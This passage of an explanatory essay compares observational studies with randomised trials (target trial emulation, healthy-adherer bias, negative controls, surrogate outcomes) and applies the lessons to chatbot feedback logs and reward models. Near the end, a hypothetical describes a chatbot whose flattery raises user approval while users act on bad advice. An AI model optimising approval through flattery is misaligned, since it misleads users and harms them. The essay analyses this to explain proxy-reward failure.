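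Some of the widest gaps arise because the trials and the observational studies compared different things. One of Bröckelmann and colleagues' pairs covers vitamin D and death from any cause. In 22 trials, people who took vitamin D had 0.98 times the risk of people who did not, while in 68 cohort studies, people with more vitamin D had 0.69 times the risk of people with less. The ratio of ratios is 1.42, far above the average of 1.04.

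But the trials tested supplements, while the cohort studies compared levels of vitamin D in people's blood. Skin makes vitamin D in sunlight, so a high level may be a sign that someone is well enough to go outside. Some people in the trials may also have had enough vitamin D already, so more was unlikely to help them. These studies are therefore a poor test of whether a cohort study of supplements would have matched a trial of supplements. They still show the danger of prescribing supplements because of a finding about blood levels, which was also the mistake with beta-carotene.

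This kind of mismatch affects the ratio. Stadelmaier and colleagues found a ratio of 1.20 when they compared trials of supplements with cohort studies of blood levels. The ratio was 1.07 when both were studies of supplements and 0.93 when both were studies of diet.

In general medicine, the similarity of the questions hardly affected the average ratio, but it did affect the spread. Bröckelmann and colleagues rated only two of their 129 pairs as more or less identical, 90 as similar and 37 as broadly similar. The prediction interval was 0.73 to 1.54 for the similar pairs and 0.45 to 2.21 for the broadly similar ones. A loose match therefore makes a large error more likely, but its direction no easier to predict.

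Digoxin, an old heart drug, shows an error in the other direction. Trials found that it made no difference to deaths (risk ratio 0.99), while in cohort studies the patients who took it had 1.61 times the risk. Bröckelmann and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in the patients studied, because the trials enrolled people with chronic heart failure and the cohort studies included people who had recently had a heart attack. It is at least as likely that doctors gave digoxin to their sicker patients. Either explanation can produce the same gap, so we can't tell them apart from the ratio alone.

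### Copying a trial's protocol

Target trial emulation, the method Hernán's team applied to the nurses' records, is an attempt to remove the differences that researchers can control. Analysts first write down a trial's protocol: who may join, which treatments it compares, when follow-up starts, and which outcome counts and for how long. Then they search a database for people who met the entry rules on a particular day, note which treatment each person started, and follow everyone from that day.

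Observational studies don't assign treatment at random, so analysts have to make the groups alike in some other way. They may match each treated person with a similar untreated one, or use weighting, which counts some people more heavily until the two groups have the same mix of ages, illnesses and so on. Neither method deals with unrecorded confounders.

Target trial emulation does prevent some serious mistakes in handling time. Suppose a study counts deaths from the day of diagnosis and classifies patients as treated if they ever fill a prescription. A patient who fills it after six months must have survived those six months, because if she had died, she would have been counted as untreated. The treated group therefore includes a period in which nobody can die, which makes even a useless drug seem to save lives. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. A review cited in *Concordance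 between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found this bias in 57% of observational studies.

They also describe a Swedish study of when to start dialysis. The study emulated a trial called IDEAL and found hazard ratios for death of 0.96 to 0.97, in line with the trial. When the Swedish team analysed the same kind of data using traditional methods that introduce biases of this sort, the association reversed.

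In the best-known test of emulation, RCT-DUPLICATE, Shirley Wang's team picked 32 drug trials and emulated each one in three American databases of insurance claims. The correlation between the emulated and actual results, reported in 2023, was 0.82. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of results moved together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. Correlation doesn't detect constant errors, so it would still be 1 if every emulation made its drug look exactly 20% better than the trial did.

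Wang and colleagues gathered 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies, including 29 pairs from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between emulation and trial results was 0.58, lower than in RCT-DUPLICATE, perhaps because the collection spans more fields and data sources. The ratio of the emulation's result to the trial's averaged 0.97 (0.92 to 1.03). In 22 pairs, or about one in five, the results differed by more than chance would readily explain. The two results matched on statistical significance in only half the pairs.

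Agreement was much better in the 62 pairs that they classed as close emulations, where the correlation was 0.83. An emulation counted as close if the database held a reasonable version of the trial's comparison treatment and of its outcome, and if the trial had none of four awkward features:

- treatment that began in hospital, which claims databases often miss
- patients who had to stop an existing medicine on joining, which is rare in ordinary care
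- a trial period before the start that kept only patients who did well on one of the treatments
- a drug that takes a long time to work, since patients in ordinary care often stop sooner than patients in trials

RCT-DUPLICATE had shown the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.93 in its 16 closest emulations. But its team devised the classification after seeing their results, and their emulations make up more than a quarter of the later collection, so the contrast between 0.83 and 0.58 is not fully independent confirmation.

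### Knowing the answer first

According to Wang and colleagues, every emulation in their collection came after the trial had reported. An emulation involves many choices, such as which patients to exclude, which traits to adjust for and how long to follow people. An analyst who knows the trial's result may, without intending to cheat, keep refining these choices while the results disagree and stop when they match. A team whose emulation fails to match may also never publish it. Only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol or registration, and even those could have been written by people who knew the trial's result. So 0.83 is probably the highest correlation one could expect from emulations done before the trial's result is known.

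Lars Hemkens and colleagues came closer to testing prediction in 2016, when they examined observational studies of mortality, based on routine health records, that were published before any trial on the same question. Across 16 comparisons the ratio was 1.31 (1.03 to 1.65), where a ratio above 1 means the observational studies were too favourable. At that ratio, a risk ratio of 0.70 in the records would become about 0.92 in a trial, and most of the benefit would disappear.

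The gap between 1.31 and the averages near 1 is weak evidence that observational studies do worse when researchers don't already know the trial result. Hemkens's studies were mostly not designed as emulations and dealt only with deaths. More seriously, Jessica Franklin and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that Hemkens's team had reversed some comparisons so that every observational result favoured the treatment. Picking the favourable side guarantees some shrinkage, as it did with the cohort studies that pointed to a benefit. Franklin's team used a different rule for choosing the direction of each comparison and got 0.98 instead of 1.31.

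Both figures can be right because they measure different things. The 0.98 suggests that routine records have no general bias towards one treatment or the other. The 1.31 is closer to what someone would see if they picked whichever treatment looked better in the records and then waited for a trial. A developer who has logs but has not yet run an A/B test is in a similar position. With only 16 comparisons, though, the size of the shrinkage is very uncertain. The field lacks a large set of emulations published before the trial results were known. The semaglutide study was published before its trials had results, and it would count as a miss, though its question differed somewhat from the trials'.

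### Which features predict a disagreement?

If disagreements between trials and observational studies had recognisable causes, we could trust the observational results that lacked them. In an encouraging early analysis in 2024, Rachel Heyard and colleagues reanalysed 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE emulations and tested eight features. Three accounted for much of the disagreement: treatment that began in hospital, the stopping of existing medicines, and delayed effects.

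The larger collection gives less support. Wang and colleagues tested a dozen characteristics one at a time. With that many tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is nearly an even chance of at least one false positive even if none of the characteristics matters, so they applied two corrections. Close emulation remained significant after the milder correction, and delayed effects narrowly missed. Nothing remained significant after the stricter one. Stopping existing medicines, one of Heyard's three characteristics, had no association with disagreement at all.

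When they combined features in one model, three remained: delayed effects, treatment starting in hospital, and a difference in the proportion of men and women. Together these explained about 10% of the variation in how well emulation and trial agreed. Their figures suggest that more than half the variation was chance, which no feature could predict, so the three explain a somewhat larger share of the real disagreement but still leave most of it unexplained.

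A few extreme cases may account for much of the sex difference. Two emulations of trials on narrowed neck arteries used records that included American military veterans. Their patients were 98.8% male, compared with 66% in the trials, and both emulations' results differed from the trial results by more than chance would explain.

The source of the data may also matter. Emulations based on insurance claims gave effect ratios 11% lower than the trials did, and for major heart problems the ratios were 9% lower whatever the source. Because the outcomes are bad events, a lower ratio exaggerates the benefit of a drug that prevents heart attacks, although Wang and colleagues describe it as underestimating the treatment's effect. These are averages for subgroups picked out from many, and they may not hold up in new data.

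Expert ratings of study quality did not separate the reliable studies from the unreliable ones. Stadelmaier and colleagues used standard checklists to rate every trial and cohort study in their one-to-one comparison. They rated more than half the cohort studies at high or very high risk of bias, usually because the studies had not adjusted properly for confounders. Yet these studies agreed perfectly on average with the best trials, with a ratio of 1.00, while the better-rated cohort studies had a ratio of 1.27. With ten pairs in one group and six in the other, the difference could easily be due to chance. Biases in opposite directions may also have cancelled out in the weaker studies.

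Kimachi and colleagues found no predictor either, after testing the year, the country, the number of studies, whether the treatment was a drug, and whether the researchers had adjusted for confounding. Their null result is weak evidence, because with 56 pairs they could detect only a very strong predictor. Their data are compatible with adjustment cutting the odds of a discrepancy sevenfold, more than doubling them, or anything in between.

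The best-supported predictor of whether a trial will overturn an observational finding is how similar the two studies' questions are. One can judge this before any trial exists by checking whether the people, treatment and outcome in the records match those the decision concerns. The size of the apparent effect is another possible predictor, with its own body of evidence.

### Harms that nobody was expecting

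Observational studies should do better on unintended harms than on intended benefits. Doctors choose a drug for what they hope it will do, so the patients who get it differ from those who don't in ways that affect the intended benefit. A side effect that nobody suspects cannot influence the choice. Golder, Loke and Bland (2011), in *Meta-analyses of Adverse Effects Data Derived from Randomised Controlled Trials*, give the example of contraceptive pills and blood clots. A healthy young woman's existing risk of clots has little effect on which pill her doctor prescribes, so if users of one pill have more clots than users of another, the pill is a likely cause.

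Golder and colleagues compared trials with observational studies on 58 harms, mostly of drugs. The ratio of the trial result to the observational one averaged 1.03 (0.93 to 1.15), and the confidence intervals overlapped in 54 of the 58 comparisons. The two kinds of study found significant effects in opposite directions in only one comparison, a meta-analysis of hormone therapy in which breast cancer was more common among treated women in the trials and less common in the observational studies. Golder and colleagues attribute the conflict to how soon after menopause the women had started treatment. Other observational research on hormones had agreed with the trials about breast cancer.

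These figures are good, but they don't prove that observational studies are better at harms than at benefits. The average is almost the same as for benefits. Many of the harms are rare, so their confidence intervals are wide and overlap easily, and in 21 of the 58 comparisons the two kinds of study differed in whether their results were statistically significant. When Bröckelmann and colleagues analyzed drug safety separately, the prediction interval was 0.60 to 1.90, no narrower than for all their pairs together.

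The argument also depends on doctors not expecting the harm. Once they learn that a pill can cause clots, they will prescribe a different one to women with a family history of clots. The women who take the risky pill will then be those already less likely to have a clot, so it will look safer in the records than it is.

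## Who took the treatment, and who left the feedback?

Doctors decide whether to prescribe a preventive drug, but patients decide whether to ask for it and then, every day for years, whether to take it. People who ask for a drug and keep taking it tend to look after themselves in other ways, so they often do better than average even if the drug is useless. Epidemiologists call this healthy-user bias, or healthy-adherer bias when the difference is between people who keep taking a drug and people who don't. *How Do You Know Which Health Care Effectiveness Research You Can Trust?* (Soumerai, Starr and Majumdar, 2015) attributes the supposed benefits of multivitamins, fish oil and modest amounts of red wine largely to healthy-user bias.

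With a real drug, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the pills and how much from the patients who take them. A placebo makes this easier to tell, because the pills do nothing.

### Men who took their placebo

The Coronary Drug Project was an American trial that enrolled men who had survived a heart attack and gave them one of five drugs or a placebo. One of the drugs was clofibrate, which lowers blood fats. After five years, 20.0% of the men on clofibrate and 20.9% of the men on placebo had died, a difference that chance could easily produce. In 1980 the investigators published a second comparison, between men in the same group who had taken their pills faithfully and men who had not. The James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* gives the figures:

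| Deaths within five years | Took at least 80% of their pills | Took less than 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% |

The gap is wider on placebo than on clofibrate, so the clofibrate row is not good evidence that the drug saves the men who take it, although it looks that way on its own. The risk ratio on placebo is 0.54 (15.1 divided by 28.2), the same as for the imaginary drug that health-conscious people preferred. When the investigators adjusted for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial, the gap on placebo shrank only from 13.1 percentage points to 9.4.

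The gap was even larger in a trial of aspirin after heart attacks. Among patients on placebo, 5.1% of good adherers and 22.0% of poor adherers died, and the figures on aspirin were almost the same. A 2006 meta-analysis found that the odds of death for good adherers were 0.56 times those for poor adherers on placebo, and 0.55 times on beneficial drugs. On harmful drugs, good adherers had 2.9 times the odds of death of poor adherers, although the confidence interval is wide (1.04 to 8.11).

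A Women's Health Initiative trial overturned the belief that hormones protect the heart. In *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes*, Hartz and He (2013) used data on 27,347 women from the Initiative's two hormone trials and measured how many of their pills the women had taken by the end of the first year. In the placebo groups, the women who took the fewest pills later had about twice as many heart attacks as those who took the most. They also had more strokes, breast cancer and deaths.

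Hartz and He had more than 800 recorded facts about each woman, including her diet, income, mood and medical history. Together, the facts that predicted adherence explained less than 4% of its variation. Adjusting for the known risk factors for each disease made the link between adherence to placebo and health slightly stronger, because the good adherers had started with slightly higher measured risks. The link also didn't seem to come from faithful use of other medicines. For example, it was no stronger among women taking blood pressure drugs than among women not taking them, and none of 70 such tests came close to significance.

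Adjusting for recorded differences had barely changed the nurses' result on hormones either, but the placebo figures show that this was no reason to trust the result. In the placebo data, the true effect is zero and the records are excellent, yet adjusting for baseline traits still leaves a large false benefit.

### Healthy habits, or failing health?

Illness can cause people both to stop taking their pills and to die. A man with worsening heart failure, for example, may stop taking his pills because he is ill, and then die of the heart failure. Facts recorded years earlier would not show his decline. The term "healthy adherer" suggests a different explanation, that people who take their pills also exercise and eat vegetables.

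Murray and Hernán (2016), in *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, tested this by reanalysing the placebo group. They could do so because the trial's statistician, Paul Canner, had kept a copy of the data after the official tapes became unreadable in the 1990s. The 1980 analysis had assumed that a man who missed a clinic visit had taken none of his pills. Men who had just missed a visit were 1.8 times as likely to die soon, so this assumption moved dying men into the group of poor adherers. When a man missed a visit, Murray and Hernán instead carried forward his adherence from the last visit he attended.

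They also used weighting to account for what the clinics had recorded at visits every four months during the trial, such as new angina, heart failure and changes in medication. Suppose only one in four men who develop heart failure keeps taking his pills. Each man who keeps taking them then counts four times, once for himself and three times for the men who stopped, so heart failure is as common among the good adherers as it would be if nobody had stopped.

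| Placebo group, gap in deaths between poor and good adherers | Percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 11.0 (6.5 to 15.6) |
| Adjusted for traits at the start | 7.0 (2.7 to 11.2) |
| Also adjusted for events during the trial | 2.5 (−2.1 to 7.0) |

So most of the puzzling benefit of placebo disappears if the data include what happened to people after they started taking it. This doesn't conflict with Hartz and He, who adjusted only for traits recorded at the start.

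The result is encouraging but should be discounted somewhat, because Murray and Hernán knew that the right answer was zero. Most teams that emulate a trial also know its result, whereas an analyst studying a real drug has no such target. Their finding held up under many variations in method. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (2018), their more refined analysis, found adjusted gaps between −0.7 and 4.5 points. It adds little, though, because the interval around its main estimate runs from −12.2 to 13.2 and even its unadjusted gaps were compatible with zero. The trial also examined patients every four months, and few databases contain such frequent examinations.

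### Testing an outcome the treatment cannot change

An analyst without such records can still check for bias with a negative control, which is an outcome or feature that the treatment cannot affect. Any apparent effect on it reveals bias. Widera applied the same logic to the semaglutide study, objecting that the drug seemed to prevent Alzheimer's disease within a month.

Influenza vaccine can't prevent influenza deaths when influenza isn't circulating, so those months provide a natural negative control. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over for eight years and compared the vaccinated with the unvaccinated at different times of year.

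| Period | Relative risk of death, vaccinated against unvaccinated |
|---|---|
| Before the influenza season | 0.39 (0.33 to 0.47) |
| During the season | 0.56 (0.52 to 0.61) |
| After the season | 0.74 (0.67 to 0.80) |

The vaccine appeared to work best before the virus arrived, but if it were responsible, the lowest figure would be in the middle row. The likely reason for this early advantage is that people in the last weeks of life seldom go out to get vaccinated. As winter passes, many of those people die and some vaccinated people fall ill, so the groups become more alike.

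The bias before the season was large enough to account for the whole apparent benefit during it. Soumerai and colleagues note that nobody disputes that the vaccine reduces influenza itself, and the doubt is about whether it reduces deaths and admissions for pneumonia. Dividing the 0.56 by the 0.39 doesn't remove the bias, because the bias was already fading by the time the season began. The result would be 1.44, which would mean that the vaccine killed people.

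Adjusting for the diagnoses in patients' records made the bias worse, moving the estimates further from 1 in every period. One possible reason is that people who frequently see a doctor collect more diagnoses than equally ill people who stay at home, so they look sicker on paper. Better information about frailty did reduce the bias in a 2008 study. MDedge reported that vaccination appeared to cut pneumonia risk by 40% before flu season, but the effect almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which patients were frail and sick.

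For drugs that people take all year, researchers look at outcomes unrelated to the drug instead. *Statin Adherence and Risk of Accidents* (Dormuth, Patrick and colleagues, 2009) studied 141,086 people in British Columbia who had started taking statins, which lower cholesterol, and had no recorded heart disease or diabetes. It compared people who collected more than about four months' supply in the first year with those who collected less, adjusting for age, sex, illnesses and use of medical care.

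| Outcome | Hazard ratio, more adherent against less adherent |
|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.72 |
| Drug dependency | 0.73 |
| Motor vehicle accident | 0.75 |
| Dental problem | 0.76 |
| Workplace accident | 0.77 |
| Food-borne infection | 0.85 |
| Diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel) | 0.98 |
| Blood clot in a vein | 0.98 |

Randomised trials have established that statins prevent heart attacks, so some of the 28% reduction is probably real. But these data could not have established it, because they show almost as large a reduction in car crashes. The more adherent patients were nearly three years older, and retired people don't have accidents at work, so employment may explain part of the difference in workplace accidents. It would not explain the differences in dental problems or food poisoning. Dormuth and colleagues tested many outcomes because a critic can usually find another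 explanation for any single one. Patrick, Shrank and colleagues, in *The Association between Statin use and Outcomes Potentially Attributable to an Unhealthy Lifestyle in Older Adults*, found a smaller difference, with a hazard ratio of 0.93 for adverse outcomes among patients who kept taking their statins.

The last two rows show why a failed negative-control test is much more informative than a passed one. A negative control can reveal only the biases that affect it, so a researcher who had picked only diverticulitis would have found nothing and declared the study unbiased.

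Negative controls can also help an analyst choose between models. In *The effect of adherence to statin therapy on cardiovascular mortality*, Bijlsma, Vansteelandt and colleagues (2016) followed 49,688 Dutch patients and used deaths from lung and hormonal diseases, which statins barely affect, as the control. In a simple model that adjusted for little beyond age, calendar year and dose, full adherence was associated with a hazard ratio of 0.70 for deaths from heart disease and stroke, and 0.93 (0.79 to 1.09) for the control deaths. When they also adjusted for sex and use of other drugs, the ratios fell to 0.53 and 0.68. The fuller model therefore implied that statins prevent about a third of the control deaths. Bijlsma and colleagues concluded that the simple model was less biased, although most readers would ordinarily trust the fuller one more. The interval around the simple model's 0.93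 is still wide enough to allow a fair amount of bias.

### One workforce, analysed both ways

All of these checks detect bias but don't measure it directly. Measuring it directly requires an observational study and a randomised trial on the same people, with the same treatment and outcomes. Many disagreements between trials and observational research arise because the studies' questions differ, and this design largely removes those differences.

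For *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif recruited 4,834 employees at the University of Illinois and randomly chose 3,300 who could join a wellness programme. The programme offered a health screening, a questionnaire about habits, activities such as exercise classes, and cash rewards. The other 1,534 employees could not join. Of the 3,300 who could, 56% completed the screening and questionnaire.

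The trial analysis compared everyone invited with everyone not invited, then scaled up the difference because only some of those invited took part. The observational analysis, which used only the invited group, compared participants with non-participants, as most earlier research on wellness programmes had done. Both analyses adjusted for many traits measured before the programme began.

| First-year effect of taking part | Observational | Randomised |
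|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | $104 less | $52 more |
| Days at the campus gym per year | 2.2 more | 0.8 more |
| Share entering a local running event | 2.4 points higher | 1.1 points lower |

None of the three randomised results differs clearly from zero. The randomised spending estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about $64 less to $169 more a month, but even its 99% interval excludes the observational saving of $104.

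The reason is that participants already differed from non-participants before the programme existed. In the preceding 13 months, they had spent $115 a month less on medical care and were more likely to have entered the running events. Jones and colleagues could adjust for past spending and past races, but that wasn't enough to correct for the differences between the groups.

Participants were less likely than non-participants to have very high medical bills, but they were not simply the healthiest employees, since they were also less likely to have no medical bills and had taken slightly more sick leave. Someone with only a general idea of who joins wellness programmes would have found it hard to guess the size of the bias, or even its direction for every outcome.

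Jones and colleagues did not include the observational comparison in their published plan, so they chose it after the trial had begun. This is a minor worry because the comparison closely follows the usual method. More importantly, selection can't fully explain why earlier research was so favourable. Their results rule out 94 of 112 earlier estimates of effects on spending and absence, including 21 of the 22 from randomised trials. Publication bias probably contributed too, since they estimate that studies without a significant benefit were only a third as likely to be published.

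### Who presses the heart?

The Illinois team had medical bills for about two-thirds of the employees in the study, including many who never joined the programme. A chatbot company usually knows how a user felt only if the user did something to show it. Some users are more likely than others to appear in the data, so the company's logs can have selection bias as well as confounding.

Meta AI's users left a heart on only about one message in a thousand. Companies publish little about who these users are, but a few of them could supply a large share of the hearts. Suppose 1% of users put a heart on one message in 20, and the other 99% on one in 2,000. If everyone receives the same number of messages, the overall rate is about one in a thousand, and 1% of users supply about half of all the hearts. Raising the share of messages with hearts in the training data, as Han and colleagues did, gives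 the model more examples to learn from but doesn't change who left the hearts.

Researchers know more about when people give feedback in words. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Yuhan Liu, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi (2025) studied follow-up messages in two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. Users can give feedback in these messages by, for example, rephrasing a request or pointing out a mistake. The researchers found that the usefulness of this feedback for training depended heavily on the quality of the user's original prompt. Training on the content of the feedback improved results on a test of short, carefully written questions but not on a test of longer, more complex ones.

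Prompt quality is a plausible confounder. Someone who types a vague request is likely to get a poor answer and then complain, and the log attaches the complaint to the answer. A model trained on such complaints may learn to avoid whatever style it happened to use when answering vague requests.

Users' own aims are another confounder, as with the medical experts who like jargon. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ran a simulation to measure how much damage this can do. They took a public dataset in which some prompts ask for help and others try to provoke harmful answers, and imagined two kinds of user, one judging answers by helpfulness and the other by harmlessness. They used artificial labels for what each kind of user would have preferred on the other kind's prompts. They then varied how often a user's aim matched the type of prompt.

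When users' aims perfectly matched the type of prompt in the training data, reward models did well on new examples of the same pattern. On mismatched cases, such as a user who cares about helpfulness paired with a provocative prompt, they predicted the user's preference correctly less than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy improved as the training data included more mismatched cases, and models designed to keep the user's aim separate from the features of the text did better still.

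A perfect match is an extreme case, and the labels were artificial. But the simulation also made the reward models' task easier than it would be with real logs, because the researchers gave the models each user's aim. A log doesn't record whether the person asking about medication doses is a nurse, a worried parent or a novelist.

### Votes that attract votes

On public sites, earlier feedback also changes later feedback. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran a randomised experiment on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. The researchers randomly gave each of about 100,000 new comments one upvote, one downvote or no vote. An artificial upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised final scores by 25% on average. An artificial downvote had no lasting effect, because other readers corrected it.

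The extra votes were assigned at random, so about a fifth of the average final score of the comments that received them came from one artificial click rather than from their quality. This kind of bias matters for rewards learned from votes at a site such as Stack Exchange, where readers can see the current score and an early vote may depend as much on timing as on merit. The day of the week an answer appears can matter too. The bias should be much smaller for hearts and copies in a private chat, where users don't see how others reacted.

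### Satisfied users who leave no trace

A short formula describes selection into feedback. Take copying as the signal, and suppose that people copy only answers that satisfy them. Then

Y = Y* × T.

Y* is 1 if the answer satisfies the user and 0 if it doesn't. T is 1 if the user is inclined to copy such an answer and 0 if not. Y is what the log records, and it is 1 only if both are. On average,

share of answers copied = share that satisfy × share of satisfied users who copy.

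Suppose a chatbot satisfies 80% of users who ask factual questions and 80% of users who want an open conversation. Half of the satisfied users in the first group copy the answer, but only 5% of those in the second group copy part of the conversation.

| | Satisfied | Of those, copy | Copies in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Open conversation | 80% | 5% | 4% |

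The logs show a tenfold difference where satisfaction doesn't differ. Nobody can detect this mistake from the logs alone, because they contain only the product of the satisfaction rate and the rate at which satisfied users copy. A copying rate of 40% could mean that 80% of users were satisfied and half of those copied, or that 40% were satisfied and all of them copied. Correcting for selection requires information about T from another source.

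In open conversation, the lack of a copy is almost no evidence that the user disliked the answer. Users leave 96% of answers uncopied, and satisfied users account for 76 of those 96 percentage points. So 79% of the people who copied nothing were happy with what they got, almost the same as the 80% for everyone.

A gap between topics would do limited harm by itself, because developers train a language model by comparing answers to the same prompt, and the model can't turn a conversation about grief into a question about tax. The problem is more serious when the wording of the answer affects T. Suppose a user asks how to tell her sister that she won't be coming to the wedding. The model could draft a message to send, or it could talk through what she is afraid of. If drafts satisfy 50% of such users and half of those copy them, the log shows copies for 25%. If talking it through satisfies 90%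 and 5% of those copy something, the log shows copies for 4.5%. A model trained on copies would learn to write the draft, even though it satisfies fewer users.

The formula also overstates how reliably copying indicates satisfaction. People copy code that turns out not to work, or a wrong answer to show a friend, so some recorded copies come from dissatisfied users.

Developers could borrow the medical checks. To test whether cheerful sign-offs lead users to tap hearts, they could see whether answers with sign-offs also go with more hearts on *earlier* messages in the same conversation. A sign-off can't affect a heart that came before it, so a link would suggest that sign-offs mostly go to people who tap hearts anyway. A friendly exchange might also produce the link, by leading both the user to tap and the model to sign off warmly, but developers would want to know about that confounding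 too. Developers with A/B tests could also repeat the Illinois comparison, estimating a feature's effect from the logs and then from random assignment among the same users.

Neither check would catch the problem with the wedding message. Giving users a draft really does make them copy more, so earlier messages would show nothing odd, and an A/B test would correctly show that drafts increase copying.

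## When does a stand-in outcome mislead?

Even with random assignment, a company could still reward the wedding draft, because somebody has to choose what to count. The outcomes that matter tend to be slow, rare or expensive to measure, so researchers often use a quicker or cheaper measure instead, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. This is called a surrogate outcome. Hearts, copies and thumbs-up are surrogates for how much the user benefits.

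Even a perfectly run trial will mislead if it measures a bad surrogate outcome. Semaglutide improved spinal-fluid markers in the evoke trials without helping the patients. The results were worse in two heart trials, where more patients died even though the surrogate improved.

### Fewer extra heartbeats, more deaths

After a heart attack, many people have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. People with these beats are more likely to die of heart disease, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this prevented deaths. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, 27 clinical centres began randomly assigning patients to encainide, flecainide, moricizine or a placebo in June 1987.

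Each patient first tried the drugs openly, and only those who responded entered the randomised comparison. 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial* puts the required response at 80–90% suppression of the extra beats. The drugs had therefore already succeeded on the stand-in outcome in everyone who was randomised.

The CAST investigators stopped encainide and flecainide in April 1989. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), a risk ratio of 2.4 (NEJM Clinician, *Final report CAST study*, 1991). Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

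Non-fatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were equally common in both groups, so doctors could not have detected the danger from patients' symptoms. Their own experience would not have helped much either. A doctor treating 20 such patients would expect one or two to die in that time on the drugs and about one without them, while every heart monitor showed an improvement. The investigators never established how the drugs killed people. They went on testing moricizine, but *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that they stopped that trial early too, partly because too many patients on the drug died of heart problems in the first two weeks.

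### Torcetrapib

People with more HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have less heart disease. Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. In *Effect of torcetrapib on the progression of coronary atherosclerosis*, Nissen, Tardif and Nicholls (2007) cautioned that nobody yet knew what raising HDL this way would do.

The ILLUMINATE trial enrolled 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. All took atorvastatin, a statin, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year on torcetrapib, HDL had risen by 72% and LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, had fallen by 25%. The investigators had planned an average follow-up of four and a half years, but NEJM Clinician reports that they halted the trial in December 2006, after a median of 550 days. People taking torcetrapib had higher rates of major cardiovascular events (hazard ratio 1.25, confidence interval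 1.09 to 1.44) and death from any cause (hazard ratio 1.58, confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19).

Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure and disturbed the balance of salts in the blood, which suggests that it did harm unrelated to cholesterol. The investigators could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful. HDL may also be largely a marker of good health, as beta-carotene in the blood seems to have been. The LDL result is a bigger problem for the use of surrogates. Statins lower LDL and prevent heart attacks, so LDL looks like a good surrogate when the treatment is a statin. Torcetrapib lowered LDL too, but the patients who took it did worse.

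### What makes a surrogate valid?

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice, whose team later analysed the WHI's observational data, proposed a formal standard. His definition, which *Informed decision‐making* quotes, is that a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists four criteria:

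- The treatment affects the true outcome.
- The treatment affects the surrogate.
- The true outcome depends on the surrogate.
- Among people with the same surrogate value, the true outcome doesn't depend on the treatment.

The last criterion is the demanding one. In symbols,

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

A steady heartbeat is a reliable stand-in outcome only if patients with equally steady heartbeats have the same outlook, whether or not a drug steadied them. This condition fails if the drug helps or harms patients in any way other than by steadying the heartbeat.

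It is also hard to verify that a surrogate captures a treatment's whole effect on the outcome. After adjusting for the surrogate, a small trial may find no remaining effect of treatment because it has too few patients to detect one. Randomization determines who gets the drug but not who ends up with a steady heartbeat, so comparing patients with the same surrogate value can reintroduce confounding. And a surrogate that passes the test for one treatment can fail for another, as LDL did. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) conclude that the criteria remain important as concepts but have not produced convincing claims that a surrogate is valid.

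### The surrogate paradox

Suppose patients with extra heartbeats have a 10% risk of death and patients without them have a 5% risk. A drug stops the extra beats in three-quarters of the people who have them, but it also adds five percentage points to everyone's risk through a separate effect.

| | Extra beats | No extra beats | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 without the drug | 80 of 800 die | 10 of 200 die | 90 (9%) |
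| 1,000 on the drug | 30 of 200 die | 80 of 800 die | 110 (11%) |

The drug improves the surrogate, and in both rows, people without extra beats die less often. Yet the drug kills 20 people in every thousand. A doctor who applied the untreated patients' risks to the treated group would have predicted 60 deaths and 30 lives saved. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the arrhythmia drugs as its example.

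The surrogate paradox can also arise without a side effect. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that it can occur even when the surrogate causes the outcome. Suppose that 100 users ask a chatbot for advice, and those who approve of the answer act on it. The advice is good for 80 of them and bad for the other 20. When the chatbot answers plainly, 60 of the 80 and 5 of the 20 approve. When it flatters them, 15 of the 20 approve but still 60 of the 80, perhaps because users given good advice don't need flattery to accept it.

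Approval rises from 65 to 75. Approval also causes benefit on average, because if all 100 users acted on their advice, 80 would gain and 20 would lose. But the ten users who approved because of the flattery all acted on bad advice.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Within each group, a better surrogate value must go with a better outcome. The treatment must raise the whole range of surrogate values, or at least not lower it. And among people with the same surrogate value, the treated must do at least as well as the untreated. Both examples break the third condition, which can only be checked by measuring the benefit itself. Among users who approved, plain answers helped 60 of 65 (92%), while flattering answers helped 60 of 75 (80%).

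### Testing a surrogate across many trials

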